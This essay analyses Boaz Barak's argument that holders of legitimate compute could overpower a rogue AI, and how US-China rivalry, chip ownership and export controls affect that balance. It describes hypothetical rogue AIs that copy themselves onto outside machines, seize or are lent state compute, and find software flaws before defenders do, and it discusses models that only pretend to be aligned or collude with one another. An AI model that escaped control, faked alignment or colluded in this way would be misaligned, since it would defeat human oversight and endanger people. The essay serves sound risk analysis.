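# Whether rival states' computing power counts towards the defence against a rogue AI

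## The argument that legitimate compute outweighs a rogue AI

Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the capacity those chips provide. A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control, and against the wishes, of any person or body entitled to direct it. It might copy itself onto machines that its developer does not own, or stay in the developer's data centres and pursue goals there that nobody gave it. It needs chips in either case, and most AI chips are legitimate compute, which means compute controlled by a government, company or other body that others recognise as entitled to it.

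Some people close to the leading AI companies think a loss of control could come soon. Paul Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote of a "meaningful risk" that rapidly accelerating capabilities will bring "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His main reason is that once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement supplies more and better researchers to work on the next.

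One argument for optimism is that a rogue AI would probably begin with very little compute, while everybody else would have nearly all of it and could run AI systems of their own against the rogue. This counts American and Chinese chips together, but the two governments with power over much of that hardware compete with each other and might one day fight. The best-known version of the argument leaves open whether their chips should be counted together.

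### Barak's version

That version comes from Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer science professor who also works at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). In January 2025 he published *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*. The sixth is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people that does not follow human intentions.

Barak starts with North Korea, which by the estimate he cites has more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and probably has biological and chemical weapons too. A state with these weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today North Korea is a pariah, 178th in the world in GDP per head. Barak concludes that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its relative power, not its absolute power. He accepts his opponents' central case, that humanity would be doomed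 if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity. His own claim concerns a world in which many actors have superintelligent AI.

He compares the two sides by their compute, which he admits is an oversimplification. People can use compute, like any other resource, for attack, for defence, or for neutral, profit-driven purposes. He argues that order holds today because the resources that go into policing, defence and safety exceed those of criminals, terrorist groups and rogue states. Intelligence multiplies what each side gets from its resources, but it may not do so equally, so the ratio of defensive to offensive resources needed for safety could shift. Still, the attacker's multiplier is finite, and the present equilibrium should survive as long as defending intelligence dominates attacking intelligence.

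Barak supports this with several observations about attacks. Costs may rise faster than damage: killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing a thousand in many small ones. He therefore expects damage to follow an S-shaped curve as the attacker's effort grows, with total extinction extremely hard to reach. He also doubts that attackers are short of intelligence. Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 7 October 2023 mostly did not advance their authors' objectives, in his view, and better calculation would have stopped the attackers from trying. (That is a comfort only where the attack really would set back the attacker's aims, which nobody can promise of a rogue AI.)

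Last, Barak rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that civilisation at some level of technology faces devastation by default. If aligned superintelligent AIs dominate unaligned ones, he expects them to be the first to discover any dangerous technology, such as a cheaper way to make nuclear weapons. That would leave time to prepare. He adds that governments showed during the COVID-19 pandemic how fast they can impose harsh measures.

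*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where Barak made the argument more exact in his replies to readers. He wrote that he assumes, to a first approximation, that people will have ways to turn compute into intelligence, so the intelligence a group of humans controls is proportional to the compute it has. He explained that he thinks in terms of total intelligence rather than of superintelligent AIs as individuals. In an example from biology, he compared the intelligence of 50 experts trying to cause as much damage as possible with that of 5,000 experts trying to foresee and prepare for it, and wrote, "I think we have a good shot".

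He was equally clear that parity is not enough. Defenders can hold off unaligned AIs if they dominate them completely, as the United States dominates North Korea in nuclear weapons but does not dominate Russia. The comparison is apt, but it does not wholly support his case, because no one has disarmed North Korea despite its weakness, and it has a treaty ally in China.

### Four premises

Barak does not write his argument as a formula, but it comes to an inequality. Let the first holder of legitimate compute have an amount C₁ and spend a fraction f₁ of it on defence, let the second have C₂ and spend f₂, and so on. Let the rogue AI have R, and let k be the number of units of defence needed to offset one unit of attack. The defence then holds if

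f₁C₁ + f₂C₂ + … > kR

In the example of the experts, Barak takes a k of up to 100 to be survivable. The optimistic conclusion needs four premises:

1. Compute converts into defensive ability, at a rate that keeps k within reach.
2. Nearly all compute is legitimate, so that the C's together far exceed R.
3. The legitimate holders would use their compute against the rogue, so that the f's are not close to zero.
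4. Their contributions add up.

Barak argues for the first claim at length but says much less about the third and fourth. The second is about ownership and can be checked against ownership figures. His assumption about proportionality covers what one group can do with its own chips. It does not imply that two groups working together could do as much as one group with the same total.

The third premise also requires more than legitimate actors holding nearly all the compute, because Barak compares attackers with defenders and leaves out neutral, profit-driven uses. A data centre used to generate advertising copy is legitimate compute, but it contributes nothing to the defence until somebody reassigns it. Barak recognises this problem earlier in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, where he calls for a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute to go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation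 at all times, and refers the reader to the argument about unaligned superintelligence. He does not say how high the fraction should be or who would enforce it.

### Attack and defence

Most of the early criticism targeted the first premise. Ryan Greenblatt gave the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that are built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of ordinary life and that natural immune defences might fail to stop. He thought that around 50 experts trying to do as much damage as possible could in principle build them if nobody stopped them directly, and that the result would most likely kill the majority of people. Barak answered with his figures of 50 and 5,000, and added that destroying 99% of a population is probably at least ten times harder than destroying 90%.

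Greenblatt accepted that the ratio is neither infinite nor constant, but disputed its size. He put the ratio for killing 90% of people above 10 and "plausibly much larger than 100x" during some intermediate period of technology. He thought even 5,000 experts defending against mirror bacteria designed as weapons might not keep deaths below 30%. Antibiotics might keep people alive for a while, but would not save most large plants.

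His second objection applies to any argument from ratios. Suppose that a rogue AI controls 0.1% of the world's resources and destroys 99.95% of its adversaries. If their resources fall in proportion, they drop from 99.9% of the original total to about 0.05%, and the rogue AI goes from being outmatched a thousand to one to being ahead by two to one. The starting ratio therefore doesn't show how strong the defence would be after a first attack. An AI that wants to take over also does not need to kill everyone, so the steep end of Barak's curve, where extinction becomes extremely hard, may never matter.

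Barak replied that he is no expert in biology and is not at all sure that intelligence is the bottleneck there, for attack or for defence. That is a fair answer to the point about bacteria, but it weakens his first premise, because if intelligence is not the bottleneck, a large lead in compute gives less protection than the ratio suggests. Greenblatt thought that people could potentially win a war even against a rogue AI substantially more capable than humans, and he guessed that defence is not at a great disadvantage at the limit of technology. He wrote that much would depend on which AIs the defenders could effectively use, since their own might be misaligned.

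Aaron Scher objected on different grounds. He expects superintelligent AIs to produce roughly a hundred years of technological progress in five, including many very lethal technologies. He argued that each is a separate threat, so a defence that stops all but one of them still fails. Barak took him to be claiming that attackers have an infinite advantage. Scher denied this, saying that the defence each threat requires may be finite but still beyond a civilisation's means at the time, as a defence against an approaching asteroid would have been 200 years ago. In a separate discussion he wrote that some emerging technologies seem to favour attackers, "maybe not 1000:1, but definitely not 1:1".

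Published guesses at k run from somewhere above 1 to well over 100. None is based on measurement, and the highest come from a single biological case. Barak, Greenblatt and Scher all want the defenders far ahead, so they disagree less than the range suggests, but the value of k still determines how much the other premises matter. A defence can waste most of its compute and still win if k is 5, but it may need every holder of compute if k is several hundred.

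### Copies with the same fault

The second premise is about who owns the chips, but the defence needs chips running AI systems that will fight on its side. One commenter in the thread argued that a large share of legitimately owned chips could be running AIs that won't. The commenter's reasoning was that AIs are far more uniform than humans, because the most powerful system can be copied until it occupies most of the compute, and that if developers fail to align their AIs, different systems will end up misaligned for the same reason. Another commenter feared a single leading project whose superintelligent AIs are all "on the same team", as copies of one another or products of very similar training. In such a case the ratio could collapse even though the chips still had the same owners.

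Barak said the second commenter's points were good and the problem was hard, and he agreed that no single entity should hold all the power. One reader expected the most powerful AIs at any given time to be misaligned, because aligned ones take longer to build. Barak replied that alignment is crucial to an AI's usefulness, so companies have an economic reason to spend more on it. Two others objected that an AI that only pretends to be aligned would be just as useful, until it was too late.

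A year later, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he reported that researchers do not see very significant scheming or collusion in models, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. He called this perhaps the most important good news on AI safety so far, but warned that the field must keep tracking it. He was describing the models of early 2026, and the argument holds only if the same is true of much stronger ones.

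A third commenter had answered the worry about copies differently, saying that AIs will probably share values with others from the same company but differ from those made by other companies. If so, that is a reason to welcome the compute of a second bloc (a state together with the firms and allied territories whose compute it can direct, restrict or cut off). A fault that spread through American systems might not affect Chinese ones, at least where their developers had trained them differently.

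The same independence that makes a rival's AI programme a reserve for the defence also makes it another possible source of a rogue AI. Scher compares building an advanced AI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some of the balls are misaligned systems, and wants as few draws as possible. With his illustrative risk of 5% per draw, one project has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned system, and two fully independent projects have a nearly 10% chance of producing at least one.

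### Where rivalry enters

Competition between states weakens the third and fourth premises most. On the third, a company that moves compute from neutral uses to defence gives up revenue, and a government that does so gives up some of its lead. If either the United States or China expects the other to leave the work to others, it has a reason to hold back, especially when the rogue AI appears to be hurting the other side more. One of Barak's readers called a world of many competing projects "worryingly unstable" on similar grounds, because it rewards recklessness in the race to stay ahead. The same reader suggested ways it might still be stable: well-behaved AIs could unite against malevolent ones, the parties could come to see conflict as worse for them than cooperation, or some technology could make contracts unbreakable. Each of these would have to work between governments that spy on each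 other.

Rivalry also makes Barak's categories harder to apply. He divides compute into attack, defence and neutral use as though everyone would classify it the same way, but American and Chinese officials would each class the other military's hacking systems as attack. Chips that two states use against each other are legitimate by any ordinary test, but they do nothing to stop a rogue AI.

Barak's own example is a good test of the fourth premise. His 5,000 defending experts seem to work as one team. If they are divided between two governments that keep their biological research secret, many will duplicate work done in the other group, and a discovery in one group may never reach the other. His answer to Bostrom has the same gap. Aligned AIs that find a dangerous technology first give whoever controls them time to prepare. A government that learned of a cheap new route to a weapon from its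 own systems might well classify the finding and not tell its rival, and the rogue AI could then attack the rival's territory while the rival was unprepared.

Rivalry can also undermine premise 2, which assumes that a rogue AI does not control chips that have a rightful owner. A state that could not find a rogue AI on its territory, or that found one and thought it useful, would leave it running on legitimate hardware. Those chips would then count towards R instead of the sum of the C's. A commenter in the thread went further, arguing that if AIs obey single organisations and hold no human values of their own, those organisations will use them to fight proxy wars and may deliberately encourage rogue AIs as a deterrent. He offered no evidence that anyone plans this. His point was that obedience to an owner, which is roughly what Barak wants from an AI, does not prevent it.

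### How the argument counts China

Neither Barak nor the commenters say how to count China's compute. Barak notes in the essay that many actors across many countries are developing AI, but he does so to explain why no single moment will mark the arrival of human-level AI. He comes closest to the question in his replies, where he agrees that control of compute will be crucial and hopes that, like money and weapons today, it will lie largely with entities "at least somewhat responsive to the will of the people". Some readers will take that to exclude a one-party state, and so leave China's chips out of the defence. Others will count them, on the grounds that any government with an interest in its own survival and that of its population is responsive enough where a rogue AI is concerned.

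A reader of Barak's blog, writing as a Chinese citizen, complained that leading figures in AI treat China as a grave threat without ever having been there. The reader called for the two countries to govern superintelligence together from its early stages. This was a call for the fourth premise to become true, so the reader evidently did not think it was true already.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Barak's overview of early 2026, gives as its worst news that governments and institutions "are not rising up to the challenge" on several tasks, including international collaboration on AI safety. Barak doubts that a pause in AI development is feasible or that governments would use the time wisely, and he remarks that it is hard to overestimate their capacity for inaction. He does not restate the argument from compute, but his doubts are a problem for any defence that needs the two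 largest holders of compute to act together. A defence in which each state protects its own networks could work even if he is right.

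## Where the compute is, who owns it and who can command it

Applying the inequality behind Barak's argument requires a figure for each holder of legitimate compute. A state's figure depends on whether chips are assigned to the country they are in, the country of the company that owns them, or the government that can order their use or cut them off. A Google data centre in Iowa counts as American by all three criteria. But much of the compute outside the United States and China belongs to different countries depending on the criterion, which is one reason estimates of China's share range from about 5% to 15%.

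A government can have two kinds of power over a chip, and it often has one without the other. The first is the power to make a data centre run a particular job, which lets the government add compute to the defence against a rogue AI. The second is the power to stop deliveries of new chips or force the data centre to drop a customer, which can weaken somebody else but gives the government no compute of its own. Either power places the chip in a state's bloc, but a chip that Washington can only deny to others adds nothing to the compute it could bring to a defence.

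### What the estimates measure

Most public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Its *Geopolitics of AI* gives counts by location and an estimate of chip smuggling, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a count by owner. An older count, for May 2025, comes from Epoch AI's dataset of AI computing clusters. The smuggling estimate is in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total performance.

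| Estimate | What Epoch AI counted | What the figure omits |
|---|---|---|
| 72% in the United States, about 10% in China (October 2026) | AI compute that has ended up in each country since 2022, including chips that China makes itself | Who owns the chips and who uses them |
| Just over 5% for China (end of 2025) | Chips that Chinese companies own, as a share of the cumulative computing power of leading AI chips sold in recent years | Smuggled chips, and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad |
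| About three-quarters for the United States, 15% for China (May 2025) | Performance of AI chip clusters, by country | Chips outside the clusters that researchers could identify |
| 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million (end of 2025) | Chips smuggled into China, at the median roughly a third of its total compute | Chips that Chinese companies bought legally, made at home or rent |

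The location figures are based on customs records and data on domestic production, so a chip counts towards the total for the country where it ended up, whoever paid for it. A server that Microsoft runs in Ireland doesn't count towards the American 72%. By subtraction, about 18% of the total is in neither country.

To count compute by owner, Epoch AI divided estimated sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips among buyers, using analysts' estimates, company accounts, capital spending and its own work on large data centres. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is close to the 72% only by coincidence, since the 71% includes those companies' data centres abroad and leaves out every other American owner.

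Smuggling could explain most of the gap between the 5% of world compute that Chinese companies own and the 10% located in China, provided that the customs-based count of location catches the smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. The total would then be about 20 million, and the Chinese companies' 5% a little over 1 million. The world total already includes smuggled chips, since Nvidia sold them to somebody, but the count by owner does not credit them to China. Adding the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 to China's count raises its share to between 8% and 9%, while the low and high ends of the range give about 7% and 13%.

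Comparing two countries' trade statistics may reveal some smuggled chips. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI considers the discrepancy consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The comparison won't reveal smuggling if the smuggler deceives customs officers in both countries.

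The 15% is the oldest of the figures and the least reliable guide to the present. China's share by owner has been falling, so an older figure would be higher for that reason alone. The dataset also lists clusters found largely through press reports and company statements, and its compilers often had to infer the number of chips from a site's power supply. China's share of the known clusters matches its share of all compute only if the dataset covers the same proportion of each country's compute, which is doubtful where some owners have reason to hide their chips.

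For compute that Beijing could physically reach, about 10% is a better figure than 5%, though even that may be too high. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China by rated performance, but Epoch AI warns that ratings may not reflect what the chips achieve in use. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

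China's future share therefore depends heavily on imports, whether legal or smuggled. American officials allow some sales. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), they decide case by case whether to license sales of certain advanced chips to China, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment.

None of these figures attributes to China the chips its companies rent abroad. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access supplies 24% of China's AI compute. If the smuggled 660,000 are a third of China's total, that total is about 2 million H100-equivalents. Rented capacity would add some 600,000 more, or about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The two organisations may define China's compute differently, so this is only an order-of-magnitude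 estimate.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in Malaysia. A count by location assigns it to Malaysia, and a count by owner assigns it to the United States. Command is divided between the two countries. The company's engineers can redirect the servers from America, so an order from Washington to the parent company could take effect quickly. But Malaysia controls the land, the electricity and the cables, and could close the site. Its trade minister announced in November that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The chips count as American as long as Malaysia does not object, but if it does, perhaps nobody can use them.

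When a Chinese developer rents Nvidia chips from a Malaysian company, the chips do not count as China's by location or ownership, even though they run Chinese AI systems. The Chinese government can tell the developer what to run on them, but only while the Malaysian company provides access. The US government can press that company to cut off access, and the company probably wants to keep buying Nvidia chips. China can therefore use this compute in normal times but could lose it in a crisis, especially one with the United States.

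Smuggled chips are more secure for China, because Chinese officials can reach the hardware and American officials can't, whatever American law says about the sale. The United States denies that the holder is entitled to them and China may not, so they are hard to classify as legitimate or illegitimate compute. For a defence against a rogue AI, it makes sense to count them as part of China's compute, since a company in China controls them and Beijing can give that company orders. But people who hold smuggled chips have reasons to conceal them, so even Chinese officials may not know how many they could use.

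The Gulf could come to have the largest disputed holding. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, plans to build a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with several American companies. Epoch AI lists the second phase, planned for 2030, at 20 million H100-equivalents, which it calls a very rough estimate based on the stated power capacity. That is about as much as the world had at the end of 2025, though the world total will be far larger by 2030.

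The United States has the most control over such a site before the chips arrive. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that advanced chips for the Emirates need an American licence unless the transaction involves only pre-approved entities. Once the operators have installed the chips, the Emirati government has them on its own soil. The United States can then exert substantial influence by working through the American partners or threatening to withhold the next generation of hardware, but it does not possess the chips.

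### Emergency powers over private companies

Companies own most of the compute in the United States, so a president who wanted it for a defence would need their consent or a law that overrides their other commitments. The main such law is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the president to make companies put national defence contracts ahead of all others, and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for that purpose. Congress later widened the definition of national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. Rented computing is a service and a data centre is a facility, so the Act appears to cover compute, although this use is largely untested. A 2023 executive order by President Biden used the Act for a much milder purpose, requiring developers to report large training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

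Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and it gives the government first claim on a company's capacity but not ownership of the company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, and a president who took over the data centres without that authority would face the same precedent.

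Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a US president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. That might end a Chinese company's lease on American servers, but it would not put the servers to another use.

China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 is broader on paper. The leadership can order mobilisation when it sees a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security. The authorities may then requisition civilian resources, including facilities that companies own or use, and the companies must comply. The Emergency Response Law, which China revised in 2024, also lets governments requisition property to deal with disasters, accidents and threats to public health or public order. One law or the other would probably cover a rogue AI. Beijing may not need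 either, because regulators and Communist Party organisations inside companies can often obtain cooperation without a formal order.

All of these powers are weaker abroad. Beijing can give orders to a Chinese company that rents computers in Malaysia, but it cannot requisition the machines from their owner. Washington can give orders to an American owner there. It has little power under the Defense Production Act over a Malaysian owner with no business in the United States, though such an owner still has to worry about American export law.

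### The chip rule of November 2026

American export law already reached far beyond American territory. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says that sellers earlier needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to supply them anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, confirmed in guidance of May 2026 that the rule on companies headquartered in China remained in force. The bureau had by then stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider set of controls that the Biden administration issued in January 2025.

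Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they seemed able to rent them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but the rule did not expressly cover data centres that kept the chips and sold their computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose in the ranking of importers of American AI chips. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule always covered such rentals. That will surprise many operators, because BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover computing capacity supplied as a service.

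On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule aimed at this trade, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows that they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

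The threshold for a "significant volume" is low, at 12 million units of the bureau's own measure of processing performance. The Vanguard USA, relaying a report by TechCrunch, converts this into about 750 H100 or H200 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The two figures agree if each of the more advanced chips has a little over twice the performance of an H100 or H200.

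The rule also covers chips that foreign companies already own. If a data centre starts to supply Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs American authorisation for the change, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already have such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 2027. The bureau exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

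Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil for any purpose, because the bureau sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with an American parent are exempt from this requirement if their supplier files monthly reports. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to them. An American company's data centre in Malaysia can therefore import chips without a licence, but it needs one to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese developer.

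Exporters must find out who a foreign data centre's customers are, and if the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. Over time, American officials should learn a good deal from this paperwork about where advanced chips are and who runs what on them. A government would want the same information if it were looking for compute in an emergency or for a rogue AI.

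It is less certain whether the rule will hold. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law, and WilmerHale questions whether the existing statute supports every part of the rule. There are also signs of disagreement inside the administration. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau attributes the writing of its own rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, told Mint that even "half-hearted enforcement" would be a fairly big shift.

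China objected the next day. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning applying American law to dealings between other countries. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted.

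Both ministries continued with other business despite the dispute. On 19 November, the day the rule took effect, Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen and called for the two countries to coordinate so that AI always remains under human control (Global Times, 2026). Chinese officials evidently see no contradiction in asking for cooperation against AI risks while contesting who may use the chips. There is still some tension between the two, because any chip that Chinese developers lose is one China cannot contribute to the defence against a rogue AI.

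### How much compute changes sides

The rule applies to part of the roughly 18% of AI compute outside both countries, but it does not bring all of that into the American bloc. Washington already had power over the chips that American companies own. For foreign owners whose customers are not Chinese, the rule adds paperwork and bars one class of future customer. It makes a real difference only to the chips that Chinese companies rent, which are perhaps 3% of the world's total on the rough calculation above, minus any that fall below the threshold or are covered by the exemption or a licence.

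Washington can make a Malaysian owner of those chips choose between its Chinese tenant and its supply of Nvidia chips, but the rule gives it no power to tell the owner what to run instead. If American companies take over the leases, which Mint considers possible, Washington will be able to give the tenants orders. If Malaysian companies take them over, the chips will be out of both China's and America's reach. Mint also says there could be a rush to smuggle the chips into China, where Beijing would have more control over them than it had when Chinese companies were renting them.

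Export controls also work slowly. The threat of losing future deliveries is serious for a company planning its next data centre, but it would matter much less in an emergency that lasted a weekend. The people able to redirect the chips in that time would be the operator on the site, the tenant with access to the servers and the government that could send officials there.

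## What happens to the ratio when rival holdings are added, left out or subtracted

The shares of the world's compute can now go into a simple model. The formula comes from no published work. It turns the inequality behind Barak's argument into a compute ratio, which is the compute working against the rogue AI divided by the compute working for it:

compute ratio = (f₁C₁ + f₂C₂ + …) ÷ (R + L)

As before, each C is a holder's compute, f is the fraction it commits to the defence, and R is the rogue AI's own compute. The new term, L, is compute that a state lends to the rogue AI or loses to it. Compute counted in L is no longer counted in the state's own C, so each transfer both weakens the defence and strengthens the rogue AI.

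### A rogue AI with 1% of the world's compute

Let the world's compute be 100 points. Epoch AI's count by location puts 72 of them in the United States and about 10 in China, which leaves 18 elsewhere. If the rogue AI takes one of those 18, the countries outside the United States and China have 17 left.

An AI that has just escaped its developer would probably control less than one point, which is about 200,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025.

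| What the holders do | Points against the rogue AI | Points for it | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone commits everything | 72 + 10 + 17 = 99 | 1 | 99 to 1 |
| China stands aside | 72 + 17 = 89 | 1 | 89 to 1 |
| The United States acts alone | 72 | 1 | 72 to 1 |
| The United States and China each hold back half to guard against the other | 36 + 5 + 17 = 58 | 1 | 58 to 1 |
| China gives the rogue AI all its compute | 72 + 17 = 89 | 1 + 10 = 11 | about 8 to 1 |

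Leaving China out barely changes the total for the United States. Mutual suspicion removes 41 points from the defence, four times as many as China's absence, and 36 of them are American. An American government that kept half its compute in reserve for fear of China would therefore lower the ratio more than China could by staying neutral.

The ratio falls much further if China's compute goes to the rogue AI than if it stands idle. If all of it went over, the ratio would fall by more than nine-tenths. Transferring a tenth of it, or one point, would halve the ratio to 49 to 1. If only about 1% went over and the rest stayed with the defence, the ratio would be 89 to 1, the same as if all of China's compute stood idle. On the end-of-2025 total, that 1% is roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents. A state could lose that many chips through a break-in at a few data centres, without deciding to shelter the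 AI.

A rogue AI that starts with almost nothing gains the most from such a transfer. Suppose it has a hundredth of a point, and the ratio is 9,999 to 1. If China then hands over all its compute, the ratio drops to about 9 to 1, which is hardly better for the defence than the ratio after the same transfer to a rogue AI that started with one point.

These results hold up fairly well under other estimates of China's share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives older shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China. With those shares and the rogue AI still at 1 point, the ratio is 84 to 1 if China stands aside and about 5 to 1 if it changes sides. If China has only 5%, the lowest estimate of what its companies own, the ratios are 94 to 1 and about 16 to 1.

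Whether any of these changes decides the outcome depends on k, the units of defence needed per unit of attack. On the original shares, if China stays neutral, success turns into failure only if k is between 89 and 99, which is unlikely. If China changes sides, this happens for any k between about 8 and 99. If k is 100, the figure in Barak's example of the experts, even the full coalition falls just short.

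### The view from Beijing

The United States can do without China's compute, but Chinese officials who did the same sums would conclude that they cannot ignore what happens to American compute. If the United States stands aside, the ratio falls from 99:1 to 27:1, or to 10:1 if China has to act alone. If the rogue AI gains control of all American compute, it leads by nearly 3:1, with 73 points against 27 for China and the other countries.

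American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so a rogue AI may well start in one of their data centres. Suppose it takes control of 10 of the 72 American points, less than half of what Google owns. The United States then has 62 points, China 10 and other countries 18.

| What the holders do | Points against the rogue AI | Points for it | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else commits everything | 62 + 10 + 18 = 90 | 10 | 9 to 1 |
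| China stands aside | 62 + 18 = 80 | 10 | 8 to 1 |
| China acts alone | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 |

In this case the ratio is already down to 9 to 1 before any rival has made a decision. China's help still adds little to the American total. But for China, the difference between 9 to 1 and 1 to 1 depends entirely on what others do, especially the Americans, who hold 62 of the 90 defending points.

Beijing would also have trouble finding out how much compute the Americans had lost. If the rogue AI had taken 30 points rather than 10, the ratio with everyone else committed would be 70 to 30, a little over 2 to 1. American officials might not know the figure themselves in the first days, and if they did, they would have reasons not to publish it.

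### How much of its compute a holder would commit

All these cases except the one with the divided reserves assume that whoever joins the defence commits every chip, which nobody would do. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the biggest owners mainly rent their chips to customers, train and run their own models on them, and use them to power products such as advertising and recommendation systems. Epoch AI cannot say which use takes the most chips. Each use has paying customers or managers who would resist losing capacity.

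The share of compute that holders commit matters more than the size of the coalition. If every holder in the first table commits a tenth of its compute, the ratio is 9.9 to 1, which is almost as bad as China siding with the rogue AI while everyone else commits everything. The rogue AI can put nearly all its compute into the attack because it has no customers to serve, apart from any it takes on to pay for its chips.

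The same problem arises on a smaller scale in research on computer security. Some studies find that defenders gain the advantage as both sides invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that how useful this result is in practice depends on whether companies invest in defence. An attacker that invests something has the advantage over a defender that invests nothing, however rich the defender is.

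### Three ways in which efforts combine

The top line of the formula adds the holdings together, which treats ten Chinese points as always doing as much good as ten more American ones. Whether they do depends on the task. Hirshleifer (1983) made this point in *From weakest-link to best-shot* about public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Economists had usually taken the amount of a public good to be the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, and under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides.

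Another economist, Scott Barrett, applied the distinction to states, first in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) and later in his book *Why cooperate?* The economist Hal Varian applies it to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, using the example of a city under attack. If one wall defends the city and its strength depends on all the builders' work, their efforts add up. If the wall varies in height, its lowest point determines whether the attackers get in. If there are several walls, only the highest matters.

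If only the United States and China are counted, with 72 and 10 points, the sum is 82, the best shot (the largest holding) is 72 and the weakest link (the smallest) is 10. China's contribution is therefore worth about an eighth of the total under the first rule, nothing under the second and as much as America's under the third. A defence against a rogue AI would involve tasks to which each rule applies.

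### Searching for flaws

Defenders would want to find the weaknesses in the world's software before the rogue AI did, and this is the task in which their efforts come closest to adding up. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes it as a race in which the attacker finds a given flaw at a rate proportional to its effort, while automated and human testing both contribute to the defender's rate. In this model, neither side's chance of finding the flaw in the next hour depends on how long either has already searched.

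In such a race, each side's chance of finding the flaw first equals its share of the combined search rate. If a unit of compute searches equally well on either side, the rogue AI wins 1 race in 100 when everyone commits their compute, 1 in 90 without China, and 11 in 100 if China changes sides. But software has many flaws. Over 100 independent races, the rogue AI has about a 63% chance of winning at least one against the full coalition and a 67% chance if China stands aside, and it is practically certain to win one if China changes sides. So even at a ratio of 99 to 1, the rogue AI can find a flaw first. The damage then depends on how fast the defenders repair it, which *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* treats as a separate rate with its own costs.

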